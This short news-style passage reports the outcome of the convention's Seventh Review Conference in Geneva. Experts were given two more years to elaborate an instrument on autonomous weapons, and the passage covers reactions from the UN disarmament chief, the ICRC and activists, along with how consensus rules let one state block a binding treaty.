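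The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November. Brazil and six other countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a rulebook (AP, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They may recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

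Countries can keep working on the September text, but they have no new duty to follow it. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can stop a binding rule, even though 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.
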